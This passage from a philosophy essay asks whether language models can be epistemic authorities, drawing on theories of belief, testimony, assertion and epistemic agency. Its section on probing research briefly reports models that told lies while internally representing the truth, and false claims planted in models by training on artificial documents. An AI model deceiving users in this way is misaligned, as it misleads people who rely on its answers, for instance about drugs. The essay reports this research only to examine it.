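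Part of their claim about abilities is now out of date. Croce, whose work they use, expects experts to find new problems as well as solve them. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that language models could solve problems that had no written solution, but Astra now does this in physics. Current agents are still poor at choosing problems, however, so they largely lack some of the abilities Croce describes.

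Whether the claim about understanding still holds depends on what understanding is. Teachers usually judge whether a student understands a calculation by asking her to adapt it to a new case, explain the steps and say what would change under different assumptions. If understanding is the ability to do these things, Astra has a good deal of it in physics, because many of its problems required adapting a known technique. If understanding requires a first-person perspective, as Baggio thinks, neither Astra's success nor any future score can settle whether it understands. Ferrario and colleagues' conclusion is therefore much easier to defend on Baggio's view than on the one teachers rely on in practice.

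Even if AI systems are not experts, they could still be authorities, since an authority need not be an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a similar point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, replying to a critic of the comparison between AI and human experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to establish that it is an expert. They also suggest that an AI system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

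### The intentional stance and functionalism

Daniel Dennett offered a way of ascribing beliefs to a system without first finding out what it is made of. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see that her queen is undefended, and then working out what a rational player would do. Predicting the moves from the physics of its circuits, or from its program, would take far too long. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He held that if it works reliably and in enough detail, the system really has the beliefs in question, and that nothing more is needed for a person to have beliefs either.

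Critics object that this makes belief too easy to have. People can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepted that a thermostat differs from a person in degree, but the difference is very large. The thermostat has only a few possible "beliefs", and a simple description of its mechanism predicts its behaviour just as well. Knowing that a language model predicts tokens barely helps anyone predict how it will answer a question about thyroid hormones. Supposing that it knows some endocrinology and is trying to help works far better.

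The intentional stance works less well when rewording a question changes a model's answer, because there may be no single belief that explains both answers. On Dennett's view, a model can therefore have beliefs about some subjects but not others. If we suppose that a model believes hydrogen is the lightest element, we can predict nearly everything it outputs on the matter. But there may be no fact about what it believes on an obscure topic where its answers keep changing.

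Functionalism considers more of what happens inside the system. It defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Cappelen and Dever quote a functionalist definition from Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. The patient believes that her tablets are in the kitchen if she is disposed to go there when she wants one. Either neurons or silicon chips could produce this disposition, but something must play the role of desire. For a language model, the best candidate is its fine-tuned tendency to produce helpful answers.

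*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes a working assumption in the study of animals, that cognition can emerge in systems with very different structures if they are arranged in the right way. Scientists have described apes and crows in cognitive terms, then bees and octopuses, and more recently bacteria, plants and slime moulds. This is a reason not to rule out AI beliefs just because computers have no neurons, but it doesn't settle which arrangement is the right one or whether language models have it.

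### Cappelen and Dever's defence of AI minds

Cappelen and Dever defend a much stronger conclusion, the Whole Hog Thesis, which holds that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. They begin with what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that anything that reliably and correctly answers varied questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, they argue, and actions involve intentions, which in turn involve goals.

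Cappelen and Dever do not rely on functionalism or any other theory of the mind. People discovered that other people have minds without examining their neurons, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to require more for a machine. They also deny that a model's strange mistakes show it has no mind. Children make things up, refuse to answer and walk away mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

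The argument's weak point is the word "answers". If answering a question is an intentional act, a critic will deny that anyone has simply observed ChatGPT doing it. If it is only producing text that correctly responds to the question, everyone can observe ChatGPT doing it, but the critic will deny that this requires knowledge. Cappelen and Dever can reply that people face the same problem in interpreting one another. However, people have extra evidence about other people, who have similar brains and did not learn to talk by processing trillions of words.

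They also offer a rough account of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. It comes to believe something by being inclined, through training, to say it, and this inclination is also its evidence. They compare this with English speakers' sense of grammar. Speakers can usually tell at once that a string of words is ungrammatical, long before they can explain why, and this impression is evidence because exposure to the language has trained it. A model's inclination to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" might be evidence for the model in the same way.

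This account is incomplete because it doesn't separate what a model believes from what it is currently inclined to say. A model told to play a flat-earther is inclined to say that the earth is flat, but it would be strange to conclude that it has changed its mind. *Deflating Deflationism* defends the more modest position that everyday practice gives some support for ascribing undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, to language models. Other considerations can outweigh that support, and ascribing consciousness to them requires more caution.

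### What researchers look for inside a model

If a model's words do not settle what it believes, its internal states might. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as representing a belief:

- **Accuracy:** On subjects where the model is well informed, the state should usually match the truth.
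- **Coherence:** If the state marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should respect other logical relations too.
- **Uniformity:** The same kind of state should represent truth across subjects, in geography as well as in medicine.
- **Use:** The model's computation should draw on the state in producing its output.

Researchers usually look for such states with a probe. As a model processes a statement, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers record the activations *a* for many statements known to be true or false. They fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

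Early probes failed the coherence condition. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly when the same statements were negated. A probe could seem to detect truth while actually picking up another feature that correlated with it. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced the failure to a pattern in the activations that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Separating this pattern from one that stays the same made it possible to distinguish true from false statements with 94% accuracy, and to detect lies that models told in realistic scenarios. This is a problem for the idea that a model believes whatever it is inclined to say, because the models had internal states that matched the truth even when their statements were false.

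A probe cannot show that a model uses the information it carries, because that information may have no effect on what the model does. To test for use, researchers have to change the model's internal state and observe the result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that internal features associated with Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Other replacements led to the capitals of Georgia, British Columbia and China.

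Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a medical case in which the doctor could ask about only one more symptom. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features associated with it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about a symptom that fits a different diagnosis. An unstated diagnosis was affecting the model's question, as a doctor's belief would. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it's unclear how typical such cases are.

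In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum, Julian Minder and colleagues planted false claims in language models and tested how deeply the models held them. They checked whether a model used the claim in related tasks, such as rough estimates several logical steps away, and whether it gave the claim up when challenged directly or made to scrutinise its own answer. They also used probes to compare the claim with the model's genuine knowledge. Putting the claim in the prompt or editing a few parameters had only shallow effects. Training the model on many artificial documents that treated the claim as true often made it behave like ordinary knowledge. However, claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. This is some evidence of coherence, since new claims were easier to implant when they fitted with what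 the model already contained.

Samantha Dies and colleagues examined 16 open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained probes to separate true statements from all others, then changed how the training labels treated statements that are neither true nor false. For statements about invented things that could not have appeared in the models' training data, the change reversed up to 40% of a probe's verdicts in word definitions, the least stable subject. For statements from well-known fiction, it reversed at most 8.2%. The boundary a probe finds between true and untrue statements is therefore fairly stable for familiar material but much less so for unfamiliar material.

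The other limit is that these internal patterns can change during a conversation. In *Linear Representations in Language Models Can Change Dramatically over a Conversation* (2026), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could represent a claim as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mainly affected claims related to the conversation, while representations of general facts stayed the same. Replaying a conversation written by a different model had a similar effect, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker one. People also change their minds in conversation, but usually not because they have read a script of someone else's conversation. If the patient argues with a model about her diagnosis for an hour, its internal state at the end may reflect the argument more than the condition of her thyroid.

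Cappelen and Dever doubt that work of this kind can reveal mental states at all. Suppose a researcher finds a group of artificial neurons that responds most strongly to a certain image, and the image looks like a dog's snout. They argue that the researcher is the one who sees a snout in it, and that something more is needed to make the neurons represent snouts. If a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that person would not be thinking about Argentina. They also argue that a person can follow a rule that no scan of her brain would reveal.

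These objections work better against matching pictures to neurons than against changing an internal state and observing the effect. The evidence that certain features represent Texas is more than a researcher's impression, because they become active when the prompt mentions Dallas, they lead to "Austin", and replacing them with features for another state changes the answer accordingly. That is most of what a functionalist would require, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that content requires responsibility or a point of view. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute about what language models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which experiments alone will not resolve.

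The claim that AI systems have no states like beliefs is therefore hard to defend. On familiar factual subjects, some models have internal states that are accurate and fairly coherent and that help produce their answers. These states are less uniform and less stable than a typical adult's beliefs. The evidence comes mostly from open or fairly small models, so it supports only cautious inferences about the strongest systems of late 2026.

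### Whether a source must have the knowledge it gives

A lack of beliefs might not count against an AI system's authority if people can get knowledge from a source that doesn't have that knowledge itself. Baggio discusses principles that deny this possibility. According to the principle for testimony, if a hearer believes something solely because a speaker told her, and thereby knows it, then the speaker must know it too. A parallel principle covers understanding. Baggio calls these counter-closure principles because they work backwards from what the hearer ends up with to what the source must have had. Their appeal comes from the thought that a source can't pass on what it doesn't have.

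Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, from *Learning from Words* (2008), concerns a creationist schoolteacher named Stella. She doesn't believe the theory of evolution, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares reliable lessons from good sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. The pupils believe her, and it seems that they now know this, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

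Baggio compares Stella's case with two others. In one, from Malfatti, a teacher named Lilith denies that human activity is warming the planet but accurately explains the scientific account to her class. In the other, an imaginary system called HealthBot-X has no beliefs at all. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis that no doctor can explain for over five years. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history, and the system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and an antibody test to confirm it. His doctors confirm the diagnosis and treat him successfully. Baggio argues that in all three cases, a source that doesn't believe what it conveys gives others knowledge or understanding because it is competent at drawing on reliable methods and information.

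A defender of the counter-closure principles might say that Stella is only a conduit and that her pupils really learn from the textbook. Baggio follows Lackey in replying that a creationist could have written the textbook too. He adds the case of a laboratory technician who distrusts modern medicine but interprets test results reliably. It would be odd to say that doctors learn nothing from her reports. A defender might instead deny that the pupils gain knowledge, but everyone would agree that they had gained it if a believing teacher had given the same lesson from the same sources. A third reply is that HealthBot-X doesn't testify, because it doesn't intend to inform anyone.

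Unlike HealthBot-X, Stella has many beliefs, including beliefs about what the evidence supports, and she uses them to decide what to teach. Baggio's comparison gives too little weight to this difference. Stella's case shows that a source need not believe the particular thing it teaches, but it does not show that a source can teach without having any beliefs. To reach that stronger conclusion, Baggio needs the pupils' knowledge to come from the reliability of the lesson and not from Stella's judgment of the evidence. The laboratory analyser gives him some support, because the patient can learn her hormone level from the printout even though the analyser neither knows nor judges anything.

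Another weakness of the HealthBot-X example is that the antibody test confirmed the diagnosis, so the doctors' knowledge may rest on the test. Before the test they had only a good hypothesis. Baggio answers that understanding comes in degrees and that the doctors gained a basic understanding from the system, then a better one from the test. This may be right about understanding, but a clearer case for knowledge would be one in which people justifiably believe a system with a long and excellent record before anyone checks the particular answer.

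A weaker principle allows some speakers in a chain to lack knowledge as long as the first one had it. Stella's pupils satisfy it because biologists know that humans evolved. A language model that repeats a fact from a medical textbook would also satisfy it. But Baggio also describes AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of proteins that biologists had been unable to work out. If biologists came to know a structure from its prediction, no person at the start of the chain already knew it. The same is true of a new result in physics that Astra reaches before any physicist does. In that case, either the AI system knew the result, or people can get knowledge from a source when nobody had it before.

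A source that doesn't understand a subject can still help a novice to understand it. The novice has to see for herself how the parts of the subject fit together, so she needs a good explanation from the source, and a textbook can provide one without understanding anything. Some philosophers deny that anyone can get understanding from testimony at all. Jäger and Malfatti disagree, and think that helping others to understand is one of the main things authorities do. Adapting an explanation to a particular novice takes more than providing one, and they list what they call epistemic empathy among the relevant virtues. A system that can reliably identify what a pupil has misunderstood, and explain that point, would provide much of the same benefit, whether or not it understands the subject as a teacher does.

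The argument from lack of belief is therefore weakest in its first premise. The patient's reason to believe a diagnosis depends on how likely the source is to be right, and a source can be much more likely to be right than she is without believing anything. It's natural to assume that an authority has the knowledge that others get from it, because human authorities nearly always do. A philosopher can still reserve the word "authority" for sources that have beliefs, as Goldman does with "expert", but that would not remove the patient's reason to believe the diagnosis.

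## Whether an authority must intend to tell us something

Doctors hold views about their patients and also tell them things. On most theories of testimony, telling someone something requires intending to. Suppose the patient with the underactive thyroid now takes levothyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone, and asks a language model whether she can take calcium tablets with it. Its answer is that calcium reduces the amount of levothyroxine her body absorbs. The answer is correct and she believes it. Theories of testimony differ on whether the model has told her anything and on what justifies her belief.

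### Reading a gauge and being told

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice contrasted telling with other ways of letting someone know something. When Herod presents Salome with the severed head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and she can see that he does. But he hasn't told her, because the head would convince her whatever he intended. On Grice's analysis, a speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to believe it and to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing it.

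A pharmacist who warns the patient about calcium has all three intentions, while the laboratory analyser has none. The patient's hormone level causes the analyser to print a number, and anyone who knows this can infer the level from the number. People can also reveal information without telling us anything. If the doctor winces at a printout, the patient may infer that the result is bad, though the doctor hasn't told her so.

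Most theorists include an intention in their definition of testimony, partly because taking someone's word involves assuming that they are sincere. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of a student who says they are from Vermont. Anyone who believes the student assumes that the student knows this and is being honest. Magnus thinks a chatbot's output is more like testimony than perception or memory, but that a chatbot can't be sincere because it has no beliefs for its words to match.

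Another reason is that intentions may settle what a speaker has said. If Sita uses the word "bat", whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment seems to depend on which she had in mind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) uses this example to argue that a model's outputs would need such intentions to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have them. Even if this is right, the patient could still learn about the interaction from the model's answer. The rest of the answer makes it clear enough that a calcium "tablet" is not a computer, and she can interpret the words correctly whether or not they meant anything before she read them.

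Elizabeth Fricker holds that testimony requires an intention, but she accepts that people learn from machines that speak. She calls automated station announcements "fake testimony". A traveller who discovers that a machine produced an announcement still has her reason to believe it, though, because what matters is that it "relays what is known". *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026) summarises later work in which Fricker denies that AI systems can testify, because they lack communicative intentions and cannot take responsibility for their outputs.

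If the model relays what pharmacologists know, the patient seems to be in the traveller's position. However, station staff maintain the timetable behind the announcements, and nobody maintains the model's information about calcium in the same way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that a model trained on text will preserve general patterns in what people say more consistently than it preserves who said it or what later counted against it. A model could therefore repeat a warning that pharmacologists have withdrawn, although one that searches current sources is less likely to.

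### The assurance view

In articles from 2005, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman gave the speaker's intention a larger role. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something gives her word as well as evidence.

Moran compares a statement with a photograph. A photograph is a reason to believe that something happened whatever the photographer intended, and it becomes a worse reason if he staged the scene to convince people. A statement, by contrast, gives the hearer a reason to believe something because the speaker deliberately presents it as one and makes herself accountable for its truth. Moran thinks that people who treat statements only as evidence can't explain this difference. If statements were only evidence, hearers should prefer involuntary signs, which are harder to fake.

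Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A hearer who understands the invitation may accept it without first gathering evidence about the speaker, as long as the speaker is trustworthy and nothing suggests otherwise. Insisting on checking first slights a speaker, but not an instrument such as a fuel gauge. The speaker's word also entitles the hearer to pass challenges back to the speaker, as when a patient sends a sceptical relative to the doctor.

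On this view, a model without communicative intentions has not given the patient its word, so she can't justify her belief by saying that it told her. She may still have good evidence that the model is reliable about drugs, but if she relies on that evidence, she is treating the model as an instrument, like the analyser.

The developer can't easily supply the missing assurance. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) discuss Sanford Goldberg's example of Sam, who takes his daughter's temperature. The thermometer's makers may have given their assurance that it generally works, but not that this reading is correct. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she gives her assurance for that claim. Freiman and Miller reply with the example of a constable on patrol who wants to know how his wife is. A paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour pass his question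 along to his wife, then pass back her answer that she is fine. These messengers give no assurance about her health, only about the accuracy of the message, yet they all seem to testify.

The example shows that people can testify while doing little more than a telephone does. But the constable's wife gives her word about her own health, and the others pass it on. When a model generates a new sentence about calcium, there may be nobody who has given their word that it is true.

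*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people who share words care mainly about the mind that produced them, and that model text has no such mind behind it. That is plausible for a love letter or a philosophical argument. But the patient wants to know about calcium, and she could be indifferent to the pharmacist's thoughts on the subject.

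Jennifer Lackey pressed a well-known objection to the assurance view, which concerns eavesdroppers. Suppose a man in the queue overhears the pharmacist and takes the same two products as the patient. The pharmacist has not invited him to trust her, but he seems to have as much reason as the patient to believe the warning. Defenders can reply that only the patient may complain to the pharmacist if the warning is wrong. That is true, but it concerns who must answer for a mistake, and both listeners are equally likely to be mistaken. The assurance seems to change the patient's relationship with the pharmacist without making the patient's belief any better supported.

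### Treating the answer as evidence

The main alternative is that an utterance is a kind of evidence. Ernest Sosa treats learning from speakers as a form of learning from instruments. On his account, both give knowledge when they reliably indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so testimony in general isn't reliable. This objection is weaker if we ask whether a particular source is reliable on a particular subject. A pharmacist's warnings about drugs can be excellent evidence even if strangers' remarks about politics are not.

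Philosophers in this tradition disagree about how much the hearer must know. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Fricker requires the hearer to find the best explanation of why the speaker made the statement, and to believe it only if that explanation includes the speaker's sincerity and competence. For the model's answer, the patient would need a different explanation, in which training and perhaps a search of medical sources made a correct answer likely. Evidence justifies her belief if she has such an explanation or if her pharmacist has confirmed many of the model's earlier answers, but not if she believes the answer only because it sounds confident.

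The patient may also be able to reject some false answers. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, models this with two numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a statement she believes is true is then:

*P*(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

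With a mediocre source (*a* = 0.6) and a discerning user (*b* = 0.9), the result is about 0.93. But novices, who most need an authority, are the least able to filter. A user who knows nothing about drugs may be no better than chance at spotting false statements about them (*b* = 0.5), and the result is then 0.6, the same as the source's reliability. If fluent falsehoods fool her more often than not (*b* = 0.4), it falls to 0.5. Iizuka acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well people's filters work on AI, whose errors may not come with the signs that give away a human speaker.

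Moran's point about staged photographs applies here too. Unlike the height of a mercury column, a fine-tuned model's answer may be persuasive because raters liked answers of that kind. The patient can still treat the answer as evidence, but she needs a record of the model's accuracy, not just of its users' satisfaction.

### Lackey's two routes to testimony

Lackey agrees that testimony often involves an intention to convey something, but notes that testimony is also a source of knowledge for hearers, and can be one without that intention. Sylvia Plath did not write her diaries to inform the public, but people who read them after her death learned about her life. Lackey therefore holds that a speaker testifies that *p* by making an act of communication if and only if, partly because of the act's communicable content, either the speaker reasonably intends to convey that *p*, or someone reasonably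 takes the act to convey that *p*.

The second route seems to fit the model. The patient reasonably takes its answer to convey that calcium and levothyroxine interact, whether or not the model intended to convey this. Lackey nevertheless restricts testimony to persons, in a broad sense that includes some animals, because persons have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman and Miller report that Billy Wheeler asks why she needs the restriction when she allows people to testify to things they don't believe. One answer is that Plath intended to write what she wrote in her diary and meant something by it, even if she did not intend strangers to read it. Her diary therefore doesn't show that a source with no intentions can testify.

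The restriction decides whether the patient has received testimony, but it matters less to whether her belief is justified. Lackey requires that the statement be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it. If the model's statements about drug interactions are reliable and the patient has reason to think so, she meets both requirements. Christopher Green goes further and calls the output testimony. He argues that a separate category for the machine is unnecessary if a belief from a machine and a belief from a person have the same content and standing, use the same abilities in the hearer, and feel the same to her.

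### Categories for machine speech

Other philosophers have kept "testimony" for people and proposed new terms for what machines produce. Freiman and Miller call it quasi-testimony. A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if it meets two conditions:

- People designed and built the machine to produce the output in a way that is sufficiently like testimony in how people experience it.
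- The output conforms to an epistemic norm that derives from, or is sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in that context.

An airport announcement counts as quasi-testimony. The date printed on a photograph can too, because people recognise it as a statement of when the picture was taken. An ultrasound image doesn't, because it isn't linguistic. Freiman and Miller use the term quasi-trust for a user's attitude when she expects quasi-testimony to be true because of the norms that govern it, and not just because of its past accuracy. On their account, the patient's belief rests both on the norms under which people built the model and on whether the model meets them.

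The definition fits announcements better than language models. Engineers choose the sentences that an airport system can produce, but nobody at the developer designed the sentence about calcium. The second condition also seems to exclude careless or fabricated answers, whereas a liar's testimony is still testimony. Freiman and Miller justified the prefix "quasi" by listing several differences, including that machines cannot joke and can speak only in contexts they were programmed for. Current language models can joke and can speak in contexts nobody programmed them for, and Freiman and Miller wrote that such progress would require them to rethink the notion. They also listed the difference that a testifier has moral worth and the machine does not, which is still disputed.

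Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes calling beliefs formed from a model's answers "technology-based beliefs". They have a non-human source, like beliefs from a thermometer, but come from statements in natural language, like beliefs from testimony. Freiman considers whether a model's answer might instead be the group testimony of everyone who wrote its training data, but rejects this because those writers did not intend to tell the user anything. He also thinks that treating the model as the group's spokesman would make it too much like a person.

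The patient's belief about calcium is clearly technology-based. But Iizuka objects that Freiman gives no conditions under which a technology-based belief is justified, so classifying her belief by its source doesn't settle whether she should hold it. Iizuka proposes looking instead at how the user treats the output. If the patient takes the sentence at face value, she regards the model as a testifier. If she interprets it, perhaps as a sign that she should read the leaflet in the packet, she regards the model as an instrument, much as someone reads a clock showing 1:55:06 and concludes that it is nearly two.

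In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) calls an output "AI-testimony" if it meets three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or allow the user to infer one. Second, an AI must generate it and an algorithmic process must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Third, the user must experience it much as she would experience testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree. The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction and a phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother. For Freiman, intentions and responsibility remain with the people and institutions behind the system.

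The model's answer about calcium meets all three conditions. Freiman's formal definition adds that the proposition must be true, and then describes the user as obtaining knowledge. But these conditions aren't enough for knowledge, because a model that picked "yes" or "no" at random would meet them whenever it happened to be right, and a lucky guess doesn't give the user knowledge. The definition needs a further condition, most obviously that the system be reliable, and that reliability would then provide most of the justification for the patient's belief.

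Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, attacks the second condition. In Bell's example, a college student gives several language models an essay question about the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one essay and hands it in as her own. Her professor realises that a model wrote it, but learns something from it about Soviet media. The definition may exclude this case because a human selected the essay, even though it looks like a good example of AI-testimony.

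Freiman could drop the requirement about delivery and ask only that an AI generate the content. That would include the student's essay, but it would obscure how a person's selection affects reliability. The student would make the professor's source more reliable if she knew the subject and chose the most accurate essay, but she might make it less reliable if she chose the most impressive one. Similarly, a pharmacist who reads five model answers about calcium and forwards the best has added her own judgment. Bell objects more broadly that new definitions do little to settle when people should rely on AI. He proposes reasoning about the systems as if they were human testifiers instead.

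### Whether language models assert

These categories would be less necessary if language models really made assertions. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that some philosophers deny that models can perform any speech acts, such as promising or asserting, while others hold that assertion may be the only kind they can perform.

In 1973, Bernard Williams described a machine that prints out whatever its internal state represents. He argued that it doesn't assert anything in the full sense because it can't be insincere. If it prints something else, it has broken down. Philip Nickel and Wheeler accept that a machine must be capable of insincerity to assert something, but think some machines are. For example, a call centre's recorded voice may tell callers that they are third in line because the designers thought this number would keep them waiting. Freiman and Miller find the requirement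 too strong, since it would exclude honest airport announcements.

Language models no longer fit Williams's description. Using probes, Bürger and colleagues showed that what a model represents can differ from what it outputs. This also weakens Magnus's argument that chatbots have nothing for their words to match or fail to match. The difference makes something like insincerity possible, but it doesn't establish that a model intends to deceive anyone.

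Some evidence suggests that language models have states that resemble intentions. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it began a line of verse, and that suppressing one of these words changed how it wrote the line. The model was in some sense aiming at an ending. Grice's conditions are more demanding because they require an intention about what the hearer will believe and why. Evidence that a model plans rhymes therefore does not show that it intends to inform a patient about calcium.

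Butlin and Viebahn (2025) avoid the question of inner intentions. In *AI Assertion*, they propose that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first condition, but fine-tuning for correctness may give its answers a descriptive function. The second condition treats assertion as a commitment that a speaker must defend, and Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail it. They add that people can use AI to make proxy assertions. If a hospital published the model's warning as its own advice, the hospital would be vouching for the warning to the patient.

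Schlangen (2025) argues that assertion requires personhood, that language models are not persons, and that they therefore produce only "loose talk". Schlangen notes that someone sure that models assert could use the first premise to conclude that they are persons. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also concludes that present models can't assert, but doubts that their lack of belief or intention is enough to show it. An enthusiast could call the models' speech "quasi-assertion" and reply that a speaker's prior intention may play no part in how the hearer gets knowledge from the message. This is a good reply in the patient's case, because if the model's answer depends on the facts about calcium in the right way, she doesn't need an intention to connect the answer to those facts.

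Fictionalists think users only pretend that chatbots assert things. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares conversation with a chatbot to make-believe. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses a similar account by Ruyant, on which the outputs are props in a game, like tree stumps that children pretend are bears. Ruyant limits his account to systems that have not been trained directly on inputs from the world. That limit matters now that developers reward models for answers that pass external checks. For fictionalists, the pretence lets the patient read the output as a warning, but it doesn't justify her in believing the warning. As Magnus notes, Mallory accepts that his theory leaves the question of justification open. To be justified, she would need evidence that the words in the game match the facts outside it.

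On Jinhua He and Chen Yang's account of artificial testimony (2025), which DuVall lists among the new proposals, a machine's statements justify belief, whether or not it asserts them, if the machine reliably shows artificial counterparts of truthfulness and caution. These counterparts are patterns in the machine's behavior, so it could have them without intending anything. The patient's belief about calcium is justified if the model reliably gives correct answers about drugs and withholds an answer or signals doubt when it lacks good grounds.

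A model's caution is particularly valuable to someone in her position. She doesn't know enough pharmacology to raise *b* in Iizuka's formula herself, but a model that marks its doubtful answers raises it for her, because she can ignore those answers. Two models with the same overall accuracy could therefore justify different beliefs if one of them sounded equally sure of everything. She would still need some reason to think that the answers the model marks as doubtful are the ones more likely to be wrong, and a single correct answer about calcium can't give her that reason.

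## Whether an authority must be an agent that believes for reasons

A model that marks its doubtful answers does some of what a careful doctor does. The doctor can also notice that two test results conflict, order a third and withdraw an earlier diagnosis. Philosophers call this capacity epistemic agency, which Coeckelbergh (2025) describes in *AI and Epistemic Agency* as control over how one forms and revises one's beliefs. If an authority must have epistemic agency, a record of correct answers isn't enough, because the answers must also come from an agent that reasons its way to them.

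### Knowledge as something an agent achieves

In *Must Knowers Be Agents?*, Zagzebski (2001) asks whether coming to know something is something an agent does or just something that happens in her. On her account, an effective agent reliably achieves her ends through her own powers. A cook whose dishes turn out well only because someone guides her at every step is not an effective cook.

Zagzebski tests the idea on a wine taster named Jones, who is very good at recognising a 1994 Château Margaux. A man named Black has secretly put a device in her head that will make her believe the next wine is a 1994 Margaux if she is about to judge that it is anything else. The wine is a 1994 Margaux, Jones recognises it in the normal way, and the device does nothing. Zagzebski thinks Jones knows what she is drinking, although Jones would have believed the same thing about any other wine. In another version,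 a benign manipulator implants true beliefs in Jones overnight, bypassing her senses and her reasoning. The process is perfectly reliable, but Zagzebski denies that it gives Jones knowledge, because Jones did nothing to reach the truth.

The examples adapt Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, points out that Black's device could alter either Jones's taste sensations or her reasoning from them, and that the two versions refute different theories of knowledge. Etcheverry (2016), in *Virtude, agência e responsabilidade*, replies that the device has to act on Jones's reasoning, since Zagzebski wants to know what happens when something overrides a person's agency.

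Ordinary perception is a problem for Zagzebski, because people do little to acquire the belief that there is a wall in front of them. She answers that their agency operates in the background. Someone who had signs that her eyesight was faulty would withhold judgment. When a belief is important or has a suspicious origin, an agent reflects on it and endorses or rejects it.

Zagzebski accepts that some philosophers will call the implanted beliefs knowledge. Her conclusion is about knowers, and it doesn't carry over directly to authorities. If Jones's friends had good evidence that her implanted beliefs about wine were always true, they would have an excellent reason to believe her, whoever deserved the credit for their truth. But Jones could not tell if the manipulator's information went out of date. An agent who checked her beliefs might notice, so people who rely on her have a practical reason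 to care about her agency.

Marchal and colleagues distinguish narrow epistemic agency, the ability to question and change one's own beliefs, from broad epistemic agency, which includes changing what other people know and how they weigh evidence. They leave open whether AI systems have the narrow kind. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and shapes the epistemic environment around it. A system that ran hundreds of searches and published its reports could meet this definition without ever correcting a bad conclusion. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that language models have the narrow kind, arguing that reflective control is distinctly human and that model outputs lack normative commitment and resistance to revision.

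### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Philosophers usually make the narrow kind precise by using a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. A person with a severe psychosis may be unable to tell what reasons she has, while a compulsive hand-washer may recognise that she has no reason to wash her hands again but be unable to stop.

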